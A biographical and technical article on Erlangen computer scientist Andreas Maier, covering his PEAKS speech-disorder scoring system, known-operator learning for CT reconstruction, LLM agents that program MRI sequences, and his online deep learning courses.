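# Andreas Maier: career, research and teaching of the Erlangen pattern recognition professor

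## Studies, doctorate and speech research in Erlangen, to 2009

Andreas Maier is a computer scientist who has headed the Pattern Recognition Lab at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), in Germany, since 2015. People who follow artificial intelligence know him mostly for building established physics into neural networks, for free online lectures on deep learning and, more recently, for papers on whether machines could become conscious. He began his research career working on software that scores disordered speech.

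### Pattern recognition and neural networks

Pattern recognition is the branch of computer science that turns measurements into labels or numbers. For example, a program might name the object in a photograph, make a diagnosis from an X-ray, or turn a recording into words. Classical programs first compute features, a short list of numbers that keep only what matters for the task, such as the pitch of a voice. They then map the features to an answer. Nobody can write down what makes a sound an "r", so engineers fit the mapping to examples whose answers they already know.

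A neural network is one kind of mapping fitted in this way. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. To set the weights, the training program runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. If experts gave a patient's speech a grade of 2 and the network's output is 3.5, a squared-error loss is 1.5² = 2.25. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It moves all the weights slightly that way and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. A test on examples kept out of training then shows whether the network has learned a general rule or only memorised the training examples.

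Maier's doctoral work mostly used older and simpler mappings than neural networks, but features, weights, training and loss all appear in it.

### From degree to doctorate

According to FAU, Maier graduated in computer science in 2005 and received his doctorate in 2009. In between, he worked on medical signal processing in speech at the Pattern Recognition Lab. He then moved to Stanford to work on X-ray imaging.

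The lab had begun scoring patients' speech before Maier arrived. In *Automatic Recognition and Evaluation of Tracheoesophageal Speech*, Haderlein, Steidl and colleagues (2004) worked with people who had lost their larynx. These patients can speak again through a valve that lets air pass from the windpipe into the gullet, where tissue vibrates in place of the vocal cords. The voice is hoarse and monotonous. They ran speech recognisers on recordings of such voices and compared the word accuracy with scores from five experienced raters. The correlation was about -0.8, on a scale from -1 to 1 where values near either end mean that two sets of scores are closely related. It was negative because a low grade on the Erlangen scale means good speech. The central idea of Maier's system, that a recogniser's failures measure a speaker's difficulties, was therefore already in use at the lab. He and his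 colleagues extended the method to children, removed the need for typed transcripts and put the system on the web.

Maier's most important collaborators were Elmar Nöth, Tino Haderlein and Maria Schuster. Nöth took over the lab's speech group in 1990, after five years of research on prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, according to FAU's *Curriculum Vitae* for him. He also co-founded Sympalog, which used a commercial version of the lab's recogniser in telephone dialogue systems. Haderlein contributed the work on substitute voices, the subject of his 2007 doctorate, which is listed on FAU's *Tino Haderlein* page. Schuster, a physician in the university's department for voice and speech disorders, was the clinical partner. She and Nöth headed the 2006–2009 project on cleft speech, and FAU's *Automatic Analysis of Articulation Disorders of Children with Cleft Lip and Palate* lists Maier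 as a team member.

A cleft lip and palate is a gap in the lip and the roof of the mouth. Even after surgeons close it, some children speak with air escaping through the nose or say /d/ instead of /g/. For his thesis, *Speech of children with Cleft Lip and Palate*, Maier used recordings of 312 such children, made in Erlangen between 2002 and 2008, and 726 control recordings from four large German cities. He assessed single articulation errors as well as overall intelligibility, and made maps that place speakers with similar speech close together.

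### How PEAKS turns a recording into a score

The system is called PEAKS, short for Program for Evaluation and Analysis of all Kinds of Speech disorders. *PEAKS* (Maier, Haderlein and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. A doctor opens it in a web browser on an ordinary PC. Adults read Aesop's fable "The North Wind and the Sun", which has 108 words in the German version. Children name pictures on 33 slides, using 99 words that together contain every German speech sound. The browser sends the recording to a server, which analyses it in less time than the recording lasts.

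On the server, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a chain of words. Every 10 milliseconds it computes 24 numbers that describe the energy of the sound, its spread over low and high frequencies, and how both are changing. A hidden Markov model, which represents each word as a chain of states with their own typical sounds, then finds the most probable words. The adult version was trained on 27 hours of speech from people without speech disorders who were making appointments. Because the recogniser has not been trained on patients, it is roughly like a stranger hearing a patient for the first time, and Maier's thesis calls this modelling a "naïve listener".

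The share of words recognised stands in for what that listener would understand. If *R* is the number of words in the reference text and *C* the number recognised correctly, the word recognition rate is

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{C}{R} \times 100\,\%$$

In a hypothetical example, a patient reads the 108-word fable and the recogniser gets 54 words right, so the recognition rate is 54/108, or 50%. Word accuracy, a stricter measure, also subtracts insertions, which are words in the output that the patient never spoke. With 9 insertions, word accuracy is (54 − 9)/108, or about 42%.

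With children, the choice between recognition rate and word accuracy can greatly change the score. In *Fully Automatic Assessment of Speech of Children with Cleft Lip and Palate*, Maier, Nöth and colleagues (2006) wanted to avoid using transcripts, so their only reference was the words on the slide. If a child answers "This is a moon, a bucket, and a tree", the extra words can count as insertions even though the child has made no mistake. In their worked example, an output with two of the three target words right and some extra words gets a recognition rate of 67% and a word accuracy of zero.

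The designers deliberately gave the recogniser only word frequencies, without the statistics on which words tend to follow which that dictation software relies on. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Systems for the Evaluation of Voice and Speech Disorders*, Maier, Haderlein and colleagues (2010) varied these statistics in tests on recordings of 49 patients treated for oral cancer. The recogniser got 50% of the words right with word frequencies alone and 75% with statistics on three-word sequences. But the correlation with the experts' grades weakened from .90 to .85 in absolute value, because the recogniser used context to fill in unclear speech.

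A second module adds prosody. It measures pitch, energy and duration word by word, together with jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the pitch and loudness of a voice. The mean, maximum, minimum and variance of 37 such measurements give 148 numbers per recording. The program picks the few features that best predict the experts' grades in combination and passes them to a support vector regression, which for a linear model is

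$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here *x* contains the chosen features, *w* contains one weight for each feature, *b* is a constant, and *ŷ* is the predicted grade on the experts' scale from 1 (very high intelligibility) to 5 (very low). The loss is zero for errors below a fixed tolerance and grows linearly above it. A further term keeps the weights small. The model has a single layer of weights, whereas a neural network has several.

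### How closely the scores matched the experts

For the 2009 evaluation, five voice professionals graded the speech of 41 adults without a larynx and 31 children with cleft lip and palate. Because there were so few speakers, Maier and colleagues used leave-one-out testing. For each patient, they chose the features and fitted the regression using only the other patients' data, then predicted that patient's grade.

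| Correlation | Adults without a larynx | Children with cleft lip and palate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert against the mean of the other four | .80 to .87 | .94 to .96 |
| Prediction from word accuracy alone, against the mean of all five | .87 | .86 |
| Prediction with prosodic features added, against the mean of all five | .90 | .87 |

They called the results comparable to the agreement among human raters. That is fair for the adults but generous for the children, since .87 is lower than every expert's figure. They also placed the system within the experts' 95% confidence intervals, but for the children, .87 only touches the lower end of the interval for three raters and falls outside it for the other two. The 2006 study, with 35 children and four experts, had a slightly better result. Its fully automatic recognition rate had an absolute correlation of .90 with the experts, equal to the figure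 for the least consistent expert and below those for the other three.

The table also shows that counting words alone worked nearly as well as counting words and measuring prosody. Prosody added .03 for the adults and .01 for the children, who mostly spoke single words and so had little melody to measure.

Someone had to remove the therapist's voice from the children's recordings by hand, so the result was not fully automatic. The team had also adapted the children's recogniser with the patients' own test recordings, so the child left out of the regression was not wholly new to the system.

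All these figures depend on human ratings, although clinics wanted a machine because experts disagree. In the head and neck cancer study, single raters correlated with their colleagues at between .76 and .88. Maier and colleagues describe expert rating as the clinical gold standard and, in the same sentence, as questionable for scientific purposes, but they had nothing else to test the machine against. Averaging a panel's ratings removes some of the individual quirks but leaves any bias the panel shares, and a regression trained on the average will reproduce that bias. PEAKS always gives the same recording the same score, which no human rater can guarantee. This is useful for following one patient through therapy, but it doesn't show that the score is right.

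The recognition rate also has to be compared with scores from similar healthy people to be meaningful, which is one reason for the thesis's large control group. Forty healthy speakers of similar age averaged 76%, against 50% for the oral cancer patients and 48% for those without a larynx. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a listener would miss four words in ten. Regional accent could have distorted such comparisons, because the recogniser's training speakers had been asked to use standard German, but Maier reports that the intelligibility score did not depend on the dialect region.

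Microphones were a harder problem because each model strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the recogniser's 24 numbers describe that balance. Changing the headset can therefore lower a patient's score even when their speech has not changed. In the 2006 study, the patients wore one make of headset and the control children used a different microphone, so the gap between the two groups reflects differences in both speech and equipment. The thesis includes a correction for the effects of multiple microphones, and *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) still sorts the Erlangen speakers into groups by headset.

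### What replaced the method

PEAKS continued after the doctorate as a collection of recordings, and FAU says more than 4,000 people have been analysed with it. Its recogniser and regression date from before neural networks became dominant in the field.

*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the lab that Maier co-wrote, describes a neural network trained on German speakers to distinguish healthy speech, cleft speech, dysarthria (which has neurological causes) and dysglossia (which comes from changes to the mouth or throat). The network was right 99.1% of the time on 860 speakers kept out of training. This task differs from grading severity and is probably easier than it sounds. Nearly all the speakers with dysarthria or dysglossia were over 30 and nearly all the others were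 younger, so an estimate of age already separates those two groups from the rest. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues still measure intelligibility by word recognition rate. In the training data it averages 69% for dysarthria and 64% for the healthy controls, which seems strange but fits the difference in age.

Grading now usually starts with a network such as wav2vec 2.0, whose initial training needs only large amounts of unlabelled speech. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) describes a version for patients with cancer of the mouth or throat. The network computes its own features in place of the hand-designed ones, a pooling step takes their mean and standard deviation over the recording, and further layers produce the score. Speech recognition is still useful as an intermediate training task, which markedly improves the grading.

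The correlation of .90 still compares well with the results of these newer methods. *PathBench* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2026) used six public datasets in four languages to compare methods that need no graded patients for training. One of the best aligns the known text with the recording and averages the probability that a network assigns to each expected speech sound. Its correlation with human judgements averaged a little over .7, ranging from .98 on one English dataset to .40 on a small set of Dutch words. The measure closest to the PEAKS word count, a recogniser's error rate against the known text, had an average correlation of .60. The Erlangen figures came from one clinic, with one language and a controlled recording set-up, so they should not be expected to hold elsewhere.

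Some of the lab's recent work aims to correct recognition errors rather than use them to measure the severity of a speech impairment. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), listed on FAU's *Dr.-Ing. Paula Andrea Pérez-Toro* page among the lab researcher's publications, uses a large language model to correct a recogniser's mistakes on impaired speech, concentrating on words recognised with low confidence. On one test set, it cut the word error rate (100% minus word accuracy) of the recogniser Whisper, which was not used in training, from 13.1% to 4.2%. That helps a patient who wants to dictate a message, but such a system would presumably be a poor gauge of severity. Maier's group found with the oral cancer recordings that a program's errors reveal less about the speaker the more it infers from context.

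Expert listeners still have a role in this research. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025), Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues, including Maier, Nöth and Schuster, disguised the voices of 180 speakers from the PEAKS recordings to protect their identity. The standard computed measure of privacy did not predict how noticeable the disguise was to ten listeners. To find out whether the disorder was still audible, Schuster, who by then had 35 years of clinical experience, graded all 360 recordings.

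## From X-ray imaging at Stanford and Siemens to known operators, since 2009

According to FAU, Maier spent 2009 and 2010 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University's Radiological Sciences Laboratory, where he worked on flat-panel C-arm computed tomography (CT). In 2011 and 2012 he was an innovation project manager at Siemens Healthcare, responsible for image reconstruction in the business unit for X-ray and angiography (the imaging of blood vessels). He returned to Erlangen in 2012 to lead the Pattern Recognition Lab's medical reconstruction group.

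X-ray imaging differed from speech scoring because physicists know very well how a body produces an X-ray image, so software does not have to learn everything from examples. This difference shaped Maier's later research.

### How a scanner computes an image

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through the body. If a source emits $N_0$ photons along a ray and $N$ reach the detector, the total attenuation along that ray is $\ln(N_0/N)$. A CT scanner measures this total along many lines from many angles, and software then calculates the attenuation at each point from these measurements.

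One way is to spread each measurement back along its ray and add up the results, a step called backprojection. If the body contains a single dense spot, the rays from all directions cross there and make it bright, but each also leaves a streak across the rest of the image, so a blurred halo surrounds the spot. To remove the halo, the software filters each projection first. The filter strengthens fine detail and puts negative values on either side of every peak that cancel the halo when the software adds up the views.

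A C-arm scanner has an X-ray source at one end of a C-shaped arm and a flat detector at the other. Doctors use it for live X-ray images during a procedure, and if the arm swings around the patient, software can compute a CT volume from the images. The beam is a cone, so one swing covers a whole volume. Patients can also be scanned standing up. *The effect of patellofemoral pain syndrome on patellofemoral joint kinematics* used 248 images of knees under body weight, taken on a Siemens C-arm.

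A C-arm CT scan needs only a little more than half a turn. In *Kinect-Based Correction of Overexposure Artifacts in Knee Imaging with C-Arm CT Systems*, the arm took 133 images over 200 degrees. The scanner measures some rays twice over that range, so the software multiplies the measurements by correction weights before filtering and backprojecting them. These weights became important in Maier's later work.

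Both knee studies used CONRAD, a free software framework for this kind of imaging. Maier, Hofmann and colleagues (2013) explain in *CONRAD* that research groups kept rewriting the same algorithms, and that the versions performed slightly differently, which made methods hard to compare. CONRAD simulates X-ray images of artificial test objects and reconstructs real scans. At publication it had 13 test objects, 30 processing steps and about 74,000 lines of code. For each processing step, it displays the article to cite, so that scientists get credit for sharing their methods. In a standard speed test, it reconstructed a volume 512 points across in 12.4 seconds. Co-author Rebecca Fahrig, of Stanford's radiology department, later also worked with Maier on known operators.

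### Known operators and the error bound

Filtered backprojection already has the form of a neural network:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top} K W x)$$

*x* contains the measurements, *W* multiplies each one by its correction weight, *K* applies the filter and *Aᵀ* backprojects. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The numbers in every layer come from theory, whereas a general-purpose network would have to learn them from examples. Tobias Würfl, Maier and two colleagues published a reconstruction network built this way in 2016.

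Maier then turned the idea into a general method. A known operator is a calculation already established by physics or mathematics that engineers build into a network as a fixed layer. The one condition is that the training program must be able to compute how the operator's output changes with its input, because it needs this to correct the learned layers before the operator. In the 2018 paper *Precision Learning*, Maier, Schebesch, Fahrig, Würfl, Christopher Syben and other colleagues showed that the error bounds for a sequence of such steps add up. They tried the idea on X-ray material decomposition, which separates the materials in an image.

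The fullest early account is Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its central argument can be followed with two layers. Suppose the correct calculation is *f(x) = g(u(x))*, and a network approximates both parts, with *û* in place of *u* and *ĝ* in place of *g*. Subtracting and adding *g(û(x))* splits the error in two:

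$$f(x)-\hat f(x) = \big[g(u(x)) - g(\hat u(x))\big] + \big[g(\hat u(x)) - \hat g(\hat u(x))\big]$$

The first bracket applies the true *g* to two slightly different inputs. If these differ by at most *e_u*, and *g* magnifies differences by a factor of at most *L*, the bracket is at most *L·e_u*. The second bracket compares *g* with its approximation on the same input, so it is at most *e_g*, the largest error of *ĝ*. Together,

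$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le L\,e_u + e_g$$

With *L* = 2, *e_u* = 0.1 and *e_g* = 0.05, the error can't exceed 0.25. If *u* is known, *e_u* is zero and the bound falls to 0.05. If *g* is known instead, the bound falls to 0.2. Knowing the first layer therefore helps more in this example, because the second layer magnifies the first layer's error. In deeper networks, only the learned layers add to the bound, and each one's error is multiplied by the magnification of the layers after it.

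A lower bound does not guarantee a lower error. Suppose for some input the first bracket is 0.2 and the second is −0.05. The errors partly cancel, and the total is 0.15. If an engineer puts in the true *g* and leaves *û* unchanged, the total rises to 0.2, even though the bound has fallen from 0.25 to 0.2.

The built-in calculation also has to be right. If an engineer fixes a version of *g* that is wrong by up to 0.3, the bound rises to 0.5, and training cannot correct that layer. This can easily happen because physical models of scanners leave things out. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications cause small errors, which engineers often correct with rules of thumb. They also wrote that they could not predict how much a known operator would help before trying it.

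### Three experiments

Maier was responsible for the theory and experimental design of the 2019 paper, and his co-authors did much of the experimental work. One co-author, the physicist Silke Christiansen of the Free University Berlin and the Helmholtz Zentrum Berlin, contributed to the design.

Würfl and Mathis Hoffmann worked on CT scans in which the arm does not turn far enough, so some rays are missing and the standard weights leave parts of the image too faint. They kept backprojection fixed and trained only the weights and the filter, using data from a public CT competition. The trained network corrected much of the faintness and ran as fast as ordinary filtered backprojection. Because the layers kept their original meaning, they could inspect what each one had learned. The new weights resembled a set that other researchers had designed by intuition in 2017. However, the network has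 to be trained separately for each scanner geometry.

Weilin Fu's experiment was on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The Frangi filter, a method from 1998, measures how the brightness curves around each pixel. The brightness curves sharply across a vessel and hardly at all along it. Fu rebuilt the filter as a neural network, kept the final formula fixed and trained the filters that measure the curvature. Fu then compared this network with U-Net, a widely used general-purpose network, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a random vessel pixel above a random background pixel.

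| Method | Score | Trainable weights, compared with U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Frangi-Net | 0.960 | less than 6% |
| Frangi-Net with a trained noise filter in front | 0.972 | 8.5% |
| U-Net | 0.974 | 100% |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Known operators greatly reduced the number of weights here, but they did not make the result more accurate than U-Net's.

The third experiment, to which Syben and Bernhard Stimpel contributed, produced a new algorithm. Doctors would like to overlay MRI and X-ray images during a procedure, but MRI projections follow parallel lines while X-rays spread out from a point. An exact formula converts one into the other, but it contains a matrix inverse that takes too much computing. The team replaced only that inverse with a simple filter and a set of weights, which they trained on simulated objects. The algorithm also worked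 on 15 projections from a real MRI scanner. Its images looked much sharper than those from the usual method, which blurs them by interpolating ray by ray. Sharpness alone doesn't show that a medical image is accurate, because a network can produce crisp details that aren't there, but this one has so few trainable parts that it has little capacity to produce false detail.

### How much training data a known operator saves

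The 2019 bound covers the worst case and does not depend on the number of training examples. Yet the usual reason for building in physics is that medical data are scarce. Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, addressed this gap with a bound on the average squared error:

$$\text{average squared error} \;\le\; \sum_{l\ \text{learned}} M_l\left(a_l + k_l\,p_l\cdot\frac{\log N}{N}\right)$$

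*M_l* is the magnification by later layers. The first term in the brackets, *a_l*, is the error that remains even with unlimited data, because a layer of limited size cannot represent every function. The second term shrinks as the number of training samples *N* grows and is larger for layers with more trainable weights *p_l*. *k_l* is a constant that depends on the layer. Known operators again contribute no error.

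They compared two ways to reconstruct a CT image. The known-operator network trains only the correction weights, one for each measurement. The alternative is a single dense matrix with a separate weight for every pair of measurement and pixel. For an image of 8 × 8 pixels, with 8 detector readings from each of 10 angles, the network trains 10 × 8 = 80 weights and the matrix has 80 × 64 = 5,120. At 512 × 512 pixels, the matrix has about 24 billion weights and takes up 90 GiB of memory.

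The constants in the bound are usually unknown, so in practice researchers fit them. Maier and colleagues trained both methods on different numbers of images of random ellipses and described each error curve by a floor and a slope against log *N*/*N*. The ratio of the slopes roughly indicates how much more data the dense matrix needs.

| Image size | Weights, known-operator network | Weights, dense matrix | Ratio of weights | Ratio of slopes |
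|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 80 | 5,120 | 64 | 8.1 |
| 16 × 16 | 320 | 81,920 | 256 | 4.5 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,280 | 1.3 million | 1,024 | 2.1 |
| 128 × 128 | 7,680 | 126 million | 16,384 | 8.5 |
| 256 × 256 | 23,040 | 1.5 billion | 65,536 | 15.7 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much data is needed. Between the first and third rows, the ratio of weights grows sixteenfold while the ratio of slopes falls. Maier and colleagues accept this and treat the ratio of weights as a measure of the memory and computation required.

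They report that the fitted bound follows the measured error closely, but they fitted its two constants to the same measurements. The agreement therefore suggests that the formula has roughly the right shape, but it does not test whether a small pilot study could forecast the error of a larger one. The fit is also not always close. With the published constants, the bound for the known-operator network at 32 × 32 pixels is more than four times the lowest error measured.

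The dense matrix is also a weak baseline. A convolutional network, which reuses the same few weights across the whole image, would have been a stronger one. Even so, the dense matrix did better in one case. At 128 × 128 pixels and with 2,048 training images, its relative error was 4.7%, against 5.5% for the known-operator network, which had stopped improving. The known-operator network had needed about 30 times fewer images to reach similar accuracy. Maier and colleagues attribute its early plateau to its design, which was meant for scans with a missing range of angles, whereas this test used a small number of views spread over all angles. They also warn that these results don't show that CT systems trained on little data are ready for clinical use.

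### Will general methods overtake built-in knowledge?

The result at 2,048 images fits the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI helps for a while, but that general methods overtake this approach once there is enough computing power. In *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021), Maier, Köstler and colleagues call the argument well founded from a pure machine learning perspective, but give several reasons to keep building in such knowledge.

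Two of the reasons are mathematical. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can only be better if it suits the problem at hand. This does little to weaken Sutton's argument, because most possible problems have no pattern at all, and he was writing about the ones people want to solve. The second reason concerns bias, the error from a model that is too rigid, and variance, the error from a model that fits the accidents of its training data. Maier and colleagues write that only prior knowledge is known to reduce both. That is reasonable when the amount of data is fixed. But more data also reduces variance, which makes it safe to use a more flexible model with less bias, and Sutton expects data and computing power to keep growing.

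Their medical argument is better. A network that reconstructs images without any built-in physics may add a false tumour or, worse, remove a real one. Some hybrid networks contain a layer that keeps the scanner's measurements unchanged, so the learned part fills in only what the scanner could not measure. The filled-in part can still be wrong, but the image cannot contradict the measurements. More training data would make a general network's mistakes rarer but would not guarantee this for an individual patient.

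The review also quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that the purpose of computing is insight. The CT experiment is a good example because the trained weights could be compared with those people had designed. Maier and colleagues agree with Sutton on one point, that the search for good combinations of known and learned parts should be automatic. In 2021 they judged that methods for learning such structure from data had not yet outperformed ordinary deep learning in practical applications.

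### AI agents that program MRI scanners

Maier's recent work on MRI combines a general method with built-in physics. On June 12, 2026, he spoke in Munich at DLD Health x BAIOSPHERE, a conference on AI in healthcare. According to the organisers' summary of the talk, on DLD's *Andreas Maier* page, a human specialist used to need many hours to program an MRI scanner, and AI agents now do it "at the cost of 12 cents".

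The figure matches one in *Agentic MR sequence development* (Zaiss, Aly and colleagues, 2026), which Maier co-wrote. An MRI scanner follows a sequence, a precise timetable of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that determines what the image shows. Moritz Zaiss and his colleagues built Agent4MR, in which a large language model writes and runs the code for a sequence. Software then checks the result against the physics and reports errors, such as timing errors, and the model revises its code until the checks pass. Here the known physics is in the tools around the network rather than in its layers.

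The test task was a standard fast sequence at 64 × 64 resolution. Zaiss and colleagues counted how many instructions a user had to give before the result was satisfactory, and compared three language models from 2025 with a student assistant who had the same tools.

| | Instructions | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4.8 minutes | €0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 15 minutes | €0.48 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 10.2 minutes | €10.00 |
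| Student assistant | 5 | 2.5 hours | €37.50 |

All three models succeeded from a single instruction when they had the checks, but without the checks they made mistakes that users had to correct, even when the models had written guidance on MRI programming. This supports the view of Zaiss and colleagues that the tools may matter more than the choice of model.

The 12 cents cover only the fees for running the cheapest of the three models, not the work of building the tools. The human in the comparison was one student, paid about €15 an hour, who had recently learned to program sequences and had never encountered this type before. A specialist would presumably have been faster.

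In a harder test, agents competed to improve a brain-imaging sequence that had to finish within 10 seconds. Each could read and build on earlier attempts. Over 28 experiments, they reduced the difference between their image and an ideal one from 0.266 to 0.1666, for about €10. A human expert reached 0.1669 with a sequence that took less than 3 seconds, using an approach the agents never tried. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later reached about 0.159. These scores come from simulation. Zaiss and colleagues say agents have also run sequences on a real scanner, but do not publish those results.

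Follow-up work has brought the approach closer to ordinary scanner development. *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA platform* (2026) describes agents that write sequences in Siemens's own development software, test them in simulation and use feedback from the scanner. Researchers still guide the investigation and review the results.

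## Heading the lab and teaching deep learning online, since 2015

Maier became a professor and head of the Pattern Recognition Lab in 2015. On 1 April 2020 he took up a tenured post as full professor of machine intelligence in FAU's computer science department and continued to head the lab, according to the FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's announcement, *Andreas Maier appointed as tenured Professor* (2020).

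In August 2025 he also became chairman of the board of FAU's centre for medical engineering, according to the FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's *Professor Andreas Maier elected Chairman of the Board of the Profile Center* (2025). The centre connects more than 150 researchers from the university and its hospital. By 2026, DLD was describing him as head of the whole computer science department. He probably took that post after August 2025, since the lab's announcement that month mentions only his position as head of the lab.

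### The lab's research

The lab works on medical imaging, image and audio processing, and the digital humanities, which apply computing to subjects such as history. FAU lists 1,475 publications under Maier's name and 79 projects that he has led. The publications average more than one a week since he graduated in 2005, so their number reflects the size of his group more than his own writing.

In 2018 the European Research Council awarded him a Synergy Grant, which funds small teams working together on one problem, for the project "4D nanoscope". Since 2016 he has sat on the steering committee of the European Time Machine Consortium, whose members apply computing to historical records. BaCaTeC's *Web business card* for him lists a 2020 project on machine learning tools for the humanities.

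Medical imaging is still central to the lab's work. *Eleven Papers and Two Challenge Wins* (Maier, 2026) lists FAU's contributions to that autumn's MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that accepted about a quarter of the 4,402 papers it reviewed. Six of the university's eleven papers came from Maier's lab. Chengze Ye presented a way to reconstruct CT images when the X-ray source does not follow the circular path that the standard mathematics assumes. Daiqi Liu's paper combines speech and imaging, the two fields of Maier's career. Liu's software traces the tongue, soft palate and lips in MRI films of people talking, using the sound recording to help find them. Doctors could use such tracings to measure how patients adapt their speech after surgery for tongue cancer.

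### What the deep learning course covers

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The syllabus of Maier's *Deep Learning* (2020), a version of his course in short videos, starts with the perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Whenever the output for a training example is wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights towards the right answer. With two inputs, a perceptron can only separate yes from no with one straight line, so it can't learn even the rule "one or the other, but not both".

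Several layers can learn that rule, but the training program then needs to know how much each early weight contributed to the error at the end. Backpropagation works this out by going through the network in reverse. Take a chain of two weights, without the non-linear step:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad \text{loss} = (y - t)^2$$

With *x* = 1, *w₁* = 2, *w₂* = 3 and a target of *t* = 5, the output *y* is 6 and the loss is 1. The loss changes with *y* at a rate of 2(*y* − *t*) = 2. Multiplying this by *h* = 2 gives a rate of 4 for *w₂*. For *w₁*, the program multiplies the same 2 by *w₂* = 3 and *x* = 1 to get 6. Both rates are positive, so it lowers both weights a little. The calculation for *w₁* has to pass through the second layer even if that layer is a known operator and *w₂* never changes.

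The course goes on to convolutional networks and then to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. A generative adversarial network has a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

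The 2020 version has 65 videos on 15 topics, dated from 27 May to 10 July. They average 13 minutes and total just under 14 hours. The last hour covers known operators, which is slightly more time than recurrent networks receive and a lot for one lab's method in a general course. The syllabus does not list the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so anyone who wants to understand chatbots will probably need a newer course.

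### From one lecture to several formats

FAU's *Index Lehrende* lists more than 40 recorded courses under Maier's name, the earliest from 2011/12. The deep learning recordings began in summer 2018, and the lab made an updated set every semester until winter 2020/21. The FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's *Video Lectures* gives high demand for free material as the reason for putting the recordings online.

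In 2020 the FAU Pattern Recognition Lab released each short lecture on the university's video portal, in versions with and without memes, and on YouTube. The "plain version", apparently the one without memes, is also available as a podcast, Maier's *Deep Learning*. Deep learning software transcribed the lectures, "largely automatically" according to the lab, which posted the text with the matching slides as lecture notes. The transcripts also appeared on the website Towards Data Science.

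This saves a lot of work because Maier only had to give each lecture once. A transcript is also much easier to search than a video. The automatic text is the weak point, because a speech recogniser's mistakes, which PEAKS used as its measurement, can put a wrong word in a definition and mislead a beginner.

The lab added programming exercises it had made for a MICCAI teaching competition in 2018 and a short written summary, with a warning that the summary is not enough to pass the oral exam. Anyone may reuse the material if they credit the source. Readers can also run and change CT reconstruction code online, which teaches them more about known operators than watching a lecture would.

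People with less background could take a separate beginners' course. The Virtuelle Hochschule Bayern, which offers online courses to students across Bavaria, paid for its development from September 2020 to August 2021, according to the FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's *Förderantrag zur Entwicklung des Kurses „Deep Learning for beginners“*. The lab also ran *Beyond the Patterns*, a series of online guest talks on current research. Speakers in 2021 included the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich and Nils Köbis of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The lab recorded the talks if the speakers agreed.

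The lab's course pages give no viewer numbers, evaluations or test results. It is clear how much Maier and his colleagues produced, but not how many people finished the course or what they learned.

### Explaining known operators to outsiders

In *You want to Learn Deep, but You don't have Data?*, Maier presents his research to people who may never have worked with a scanner. He begins with a problem they probably know: deep learning needs huge numbers of examples, and medicine rarely has them. He then states his idea in one sentence: "we do not want to learn things that we already know". The post uses pictures, examples and links to working code instead of equations.

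His best argument is a calculation of how many weights a network would need to learn the whole CT reconstruction as one matrix. A volume with 512 points along each edge has 512³ points, and a scan with 512 images of 512 × 512 pixels gives the same number of measurements. The matrix needs a weight for every pair of point and measurement, or 512⁶, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. At four bytes each, these weights take up roughly 65,000 terabytes, so readers can see without any theory that the approach is hopeless. However, the calculation rules out only the most wasteful kind of network, which is a weak comparison, like the dense matrix in the 2026 experiments.

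Another example comes from orthopaedics, where a surgeon measuring a fracture would prefer an image made with parallel rays, which shows everything at its true size. X-rays spread out from a point, so a bone close to the source looks larger than one further away. With the detector 120 cm from the source, a 10 cm bone casts a 12 cm image at a distance of 100 cm and a 13.3 cm image at 90 cm. Maier produces parallel-ray images with the kind of trained filter that his group used to match MRI to X-ray images, but in the opposite direction. The training images contained only noise and ellipses, yet the filter also worked on a phantom, an artificial body used for testing. He calls the results impressive, although a phantom is an easier test than a patient.

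The post simplifies the theory in ways that favour his method. Maier writes that the error falls to zero once all operations are known, but this is true only if every built-in calculation matches the real scanner. He also writes that having fewer weights is "very beneficial" for the number of training samples needed. In his group's 2026 experiments, models with fewer weights did need less training data, but the reduction in data was far smaller than the reduction in weights.

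He also says that a recent paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* "confirmed the intuition" that prior knowledge helps. He credits the result to "the authors" without mentioning in the post that he was the first author, so readers could easily take the paper for independent support. But he does tell them that many machine learning researchers frown on the idea, and the linked code lets sceptics try the examples themselves.

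### Public statements on AI

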